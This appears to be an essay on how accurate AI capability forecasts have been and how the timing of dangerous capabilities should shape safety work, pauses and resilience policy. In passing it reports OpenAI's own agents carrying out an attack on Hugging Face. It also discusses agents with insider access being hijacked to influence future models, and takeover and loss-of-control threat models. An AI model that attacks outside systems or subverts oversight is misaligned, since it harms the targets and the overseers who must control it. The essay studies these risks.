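Some of the apparent bias arises because events that happen earlier than forecast can be counted before any that happen later. Suppose 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts each give a different event an even chance of happening within ten years. If the chance is the same every year, about 13 of the events will have happened after two years. The forecasts for those 13 will look at least eight years too slow, and no forecast can look too fast until the ten years have passed. The forecasts about Millennium Prize problems and the virology test have this weakness. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date don't, because the score can turn out higher or lower than forecast.

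How much to correct a forecast also depends on who made it. The next table converts each forecaster's errors into a pace relative to the prediction and applies that pace to a milestone the forecaster expects in four years.

| Forecaster | Actual pace compared with forecast | Corrected wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, graded on 2025 | 0.65 times | 6.2 years |
| AI 2027, graded in August 2026 | 0.7 to 0.9 times | 4.4 to 5.7 years |
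| Company leaders, by Todd's rule | 0.33 to 1 times | 4 to 12 years |
| Cotra's ten tasks | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 2.7 to 3.1 years |

The track record therefore supports moving forecasts earlier if they still rely on the slow trend from before 2024, and later if they use reasoning like that of AI 2027.

Sarma and colleagues propose holding contests on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, then giving accurate forecasters more weight on long-range questions. So far there is little evidence that short-term accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

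The accuracy of forecasts also depends on the kind of gap. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, scored earlier AI forecasts by category, it found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts had no clear bias. Combined with the newer results, this is a fair reason to expect faster progress in mathematics, coding and finding software flaws than the typical expert does, but it gives little support for earlier dates in forecasts that depend on laboratory skill or on learning a job over several months.

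Better questions could test those other gaps directly. For example, forecasters could predict what share of two- to four-hour research tasks OpenAI's agents will complete without help next October, or how many beginners will succeed if someone repeats the virus trial with newer models. Parry and colleagues have already asked the second question. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of beginners with language models to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030.

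## What does the size of the gap imply for safety work now?

Estimates of when a dangerous capability will arrive matter for safety work because a project that takes three years has to begin three years before anyone needs the result. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said she loses sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond to it.

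### Lead time

Suppose a capability has the same probability *q* of arriving in each year. If a project takes *L* years and starts after a delay of *d* years, the probability that the capability arrives before the project is finished is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*L* + *d*</sup>

With a yearly chance of 20%, a three-year project that begins now has a 49% chance of being late. If it begins a year from now, the chance is 59%.

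| Project | Late if the yearly chance is 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, begun now | 3% | 11% | 29% |
| One year, begun now | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Three years, begun now | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| Three years, begun in a year | 19% | 59% | 94% |

Delaying the three-year project by a year does the most harm in the middle column, where it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of finishing too late. It adds only about 4 points when the yearly chance is 5%, because there is probably plenty of time, and 6 when the yearly chance is 50%, because the project would probably have been late anyway. Someone who thinks the capability is very near should therefore look for shorter projects rather than rush to start long ones.

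Safety work that finishes late can still be useful. For example, a company that fixes a software flaw after one attack may prevent another. Being late matters most when nobody can undo the harm, as with a lasting loss of control.

Even a safety project that takes only months can be outdated by the time it's finished. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network for testing cyber attacks, and "it was solved the first time we used it", the institute said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February every five months or less, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At that rate, the length doubles while a test like Zero Energy is being built, so its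 designers have to plan for more capable models than the ones available when they start.

### The case for waiting

Early work may address the wrong systems, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. The philosopher Toby Ord called this problem nearsightedness in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). Recent safety work has aged quickly. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for inability arguments in 2024, and less than two years later Anthropic began to find such arguments hard to make. Continual learning could also make one-off inspections before release outdated.

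Later models may also make the research much faster. Suppose a project needs three years of work at today's pace, and in a year AI will let researchers work four times as fast. A team that waits a year can then do the whole project in nine months, finishing 1.75 years from now. If the capability has a 20% chance of arriving each year, that team has a 32% chance of finishing too late, compared with 49% for a team that starts now and never uses the better models.

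Money and political attention are limited too. A researcher who spends three years on a distant danger can't spend them on a present one. Governments rarely return to a subject soon after passing a law on it, so a rule designed for the wrong danger may last for years. People may also take later warnings less seriously if early ones prove premature. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour preparing for automated AI research but aren't certain that deliberately slowing it would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly.

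### The case for starting early

A team can start now and still use the better models when they arrive. In the example above, it would finish a third of the project in the first year. With the better models, the remaining two years' worth of work would take six months, so the team would finish after 1.5 years, with a 28% chance of being late. That chance is only 4 percentage points lower than if the team had waited, and the advantage depends on the first year's work being useful. A funder could reasonably decide that a year of salaries would do more good elsewhere.

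An early start helps more if better models also bring the danger sooner. Suppose the yearly chance that the danger arrives rises from 20% to 40% after the first year. The team that waits is then late 45% of the time and the team that starts now 38% of the time, so the advantage of starting now grows to 7 percentage points. This is realistic because the same coding agents can help with both safety research and building stronger models, and METR thinks they have already helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic.

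Much safety work doesn't get four times faster with better AI. Ord uses the term serial depth for work where each step depends on the one before, so extra workers can't shorten it much. Governments negotiating a standard have to consult companies and one another, and a new agency has to hire people and earn their trust. If AI doesn't speed up a three-year project of this kind, waiting a year to start raises the chance of being late from 49% to 59%, as in the first calculation.

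Ord also argued that early work can change the direction of a field and help it grow. Monitoring is easier to build into a company's research systems before thousands of agents depend on them, and a researcher who trains two others now will have more help later. He concluded that people should concentrate on this kind of work while a danger is decades away, and turn to more specific problems as it approaches. When Ord was writing, most people in the field thought dangerous AI was decades away. If it may be only a year or two away, his argument now favours work on specific problems.

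In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked with Ord at Oxford, argued that when nobody knows when a danger will come, people should give extra weight to the possibility that it comes soon, even if this is unlikely. Only the people working now can help if it comes soon, while a later date would give many more people time to work on it, and each additional person would probably make less difference. The argument applies to AI if there is a real chance that it will arrive soon, even without a forecast that it will.

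Early work also prepares for a sudden rise in political attention. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He could ask AISI for advice because an earlier government had founded it three years before. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and attracting technical experts despite paying less than the private sector. If a similar institute took as long to develop, a country that founded one now would not have it ready until late 2029.

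### What to work on

The estimated date affects which project a team should choose as well as when to start it. Suppose the options are a one-year monitoring project and a three-year alignment project, and the alignment project would be worth three times as much if finished in time. Each project's expected value is its value if finished in time multiplied by the chance of finishing in time.

| Yearly chance that the capability arrives | Monitoring (1 year) | Alignment (3 years) |
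|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.57 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The alignment project is better unless the yearly chance is above about 42%. That threshold depends on the factor of three, which is invented. But the example shows why people who agree about the value of alignment research can still disagree about whether to begin a long project now.

#### Work that pays off within a year

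Companies can quickly improve how they monitor their own agents. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and faster detection would have been useful even without any advance in alignment. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI agents doing research already have a trusted insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of one of these agents could subtly influence the models it helps to build. Limiting each agent's access would reduce this risk whether or not full automation is near.

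Outside evaluators who work inside companies could also help within months. thezvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of this. It has also suggested publishing the perplexity of its base models over time as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a base model has completed only the first stage of training. Regular perplexity figures could show outsiders an acceleration before a public release does, although better text prediction doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has.

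Incident response needs some preparation but no scientific breakthrough. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers.

#### Work that needs several years

Alignment research may need several years because nobody yet knows which methods will work on much more capable models. Drafting standards can take less time. AISI plans to publish voluntary drafts within weeks, but turning a draft into rules that companies must follow and inspectors can check takes much longer.

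Institutions take even longer to build, and starting one early doesn't guarantee that it will have enough power or money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI can't legally require companies to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

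Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. If a dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving each year, there is about a one-in-five chance that it arrives before the summit. Burnham has accepted that the world can't wait until then, and AISI will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

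#### Work that is useful on any timeline

The House of Lords Library notes that uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control makes it hard for governments to prepare for one. Some measures avoid much of this difficulty because they have other benefits. Fixing old software protects hospitals from ordinary criminals as well as AI agents, and backups help after a fire or a cyber attack.

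Fist and colleagues looked for policies that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never became dangerous. They also wanted to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or slowing the use of existing AI. Their 23 recommendations include work on transparency, resilience and ways to verify that rivals are keeping an agreement. These criteria are useful, but they tend to exclude the most expensive measures, such as a long pause, which may be worthwhile only if the danger is serious. A government that adopted only these recommendations would be relying on low-cost measures to be enough.

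### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, proposed another way to think about the available time, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer runs from a capability's first appearance in a leading model to its wide availability. At first only a few companies can offer the capability, and they can restrict who uses it. Costs then fall and other developers catch up, until someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability. Toner thinks governments should use the buffer to prepare, because keeping a capability restricted permanently would be very difficult.

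With the buffer, people don't have to predict when a capability will first appear. They can watch for it in the strongest models and then start work on defences, provided they can finish before the buffer ends.

The length of the buffer between closed and open models depends on the measure and the year. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the average lag at about three months. For cyber abilities, the AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

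If that range also applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model could match Astra as early as January 2027 instead of April. A hospital could install overdue updates in that time but probably couldn't replace old equipment. AISI's estimate of the doubling time also suggests that by the time open models caught up, the best closed models could handle cyber tasks about twice as long, so defenders would already have something new to prepare for.

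Companies can lengthen the buffer by disclosing a capability early. OpenAI warned about Astra in August, almost a month before the model's release, which gave attentive defenders that much more time to prepare. If a company instead uses a model internally for three months before anyone outside learns what it can do, defenders lose three months of preparation time.

The buffer protects only against dangers that depend on wide availability, and it offers no protection if a thief steals a model before its release. A criminal group that can't get past a company's safeguards may have to wait for an open model. But a loss of control can begin inside the company that first develops the capability, as the attack on Hugging Face did, and automated AI research doesn't need outside users either. Defences against these dangers must be ready before the capability appears.

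### The AI Security Institute's letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, described the problem of lead time in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, which the government published the next day. They wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that they "remain highly uncertain" about this belief. The Straits Times reported that they also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

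The letter draws on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to Inc. Russia. By these figures, AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research, and Claude led 26% of it. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

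These figures measure how much AI the companies use, and are weaker evidence of how much progress it produces. Six workdays of agent work may include many failed attempts, and someone has to read the successful ones. The figures still support one of AISI's main warnings, that research can become dangerous before it is fully automated. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. A mistake that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models, which may then help to build and check the one after that.

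The time people need to check results limits how far the prospect of faster research can justify delaying safety work. If AI did all the writing and experiments in a safety project instantly but people still had to spend nine months checking the results, the project would take nine months. Companies could save that time by letting AI check its own work, but then the safety of the next model would depend on systems whose reliability was still in question.

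In its *Technical primer*, published with the letter, the AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. It also says that progress could slow. Inc. Russia reports that the letter mentions shortages of computing power and training data as possible causes of a slowdown, along with models' inability to interpret ambiguous results without help. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own measurements.

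The letter is therefore better evidence that governments should prepare for fast progress than that fast progress will happen. It is more credible than a company's warning because AISI has no model to sell, although its work depends on access that companies can withdraw. AISI proposes voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. Each developer currently decides how much risk to accept, and outsiders often can't check whether it keeps to its limit.

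### Pause, adapt or plan for both

#### Slow or pause development

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, or at least slow, development of the most advanced models. Ideally, the whole industry would pause first and an international agreement would follow. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If a misaligned one built its successors, people might be unable to correct the problem later. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself.

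Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, reached a similar position in November 2026. According to thezvi, he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon and could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better.

The lead-time calculation supports this view if the danger is near. If the capability has a 50% chance of arriving each year, a three-year alignment project has an 88% chance of finishing too late. Pausing development for a year while the project continued would leave two years in which the capability could arrive first, lowering that chance to 75%. A two-year pause would lower it to 50%. A short pause therefore wouldn't give a long project enough time, which is a reason to end the pause when safety has improved, as Christiano proposes, rather than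 on a fixed date. But nobody can say in advance how long that would take.

A pause by one company gives its rivals a chance to catch up. An international pause requires countries to check each other's compliance, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Cyber attacks would continue during a pause because models capable of them already exist. The case for an immediate pause also relies heavily on dates that were revised after a single assessment by METR. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

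Preparing for a pause also takes time. Fist and colleagues propose first defining when automated AI research becomes a severe risk, then giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. They say this will be impossible without preparation now. Someone who expects to need a pause only in 2029 therefore has good reason to start funding ways to verify one today.

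#### Build resilience while effects spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have more time to adapt than forecasts of AI capabilities suggest. A better model has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. AI may improve quickly while its effects spread slowly enough for governments to respond.

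Narayanan and Kapoor prioritize resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm whatever model causes it. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can block suspicious messages from any source. They also oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one could then affect everyone.

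Most of the economy has adopted AI slowly so far, with no large effect on employment. The companies that build AI are adopting it faster, as the rapid growth of agent work at OpenAI shows. Attackers can also use AI without the reorganisation that a factory would need. Britain recorded more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times, and one of them forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

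Resilience is the strongest approach to misuse because defenders can prepare for a known type of attack and recover afterwards. It is weaker against a lasting loss of control, which might leave no chance to recover.

#### Plan for short and long timelines

thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Planning for both doesn't rule out a pause. He also thinks people need more time, because he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well.

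Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, with a 50% chance each year that the capability arrives, or slow, with a 5% chance. A three-year project that begins now would have a 51% chance of finishing too late, about the same as if the yearly chance were a constant 20%. But if three years pass and the capability hasn't arrived, the probability that progress is slow rises from 50% to 87%. People could then commit to long projects with much more confidence, whereas protection against the fast case has to come from work done in the next year or so.

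This supports doing monitoring, security and incident response first, as Cotton-Barratt's argument also implies. It doesn't support putting off all the longer work, because a three-year delay would leave only two years for it if the danger arrived in year five. Organisations could start now on steps that better AI won't shorten, such as hiring staff, consulting governments and agreeing on what inspectors may see. They could postpone work that future models are likely to make easier, such as writing analysis software or running large numbers of experiments.

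The main weakness of planning for both is that it can become an excuse not to choose. A government with one team of experts can't give full attention to a pause agreement, hospital security and a new regulator in the same month. An organisation that can do only one thing should probably do what it is best placed to do. A hospital can defend itself better against cyber attacks, but it can't align a model. An AI company can monitor its agents today and is one of the few places where researchers can test alignment methods on the strongest models.
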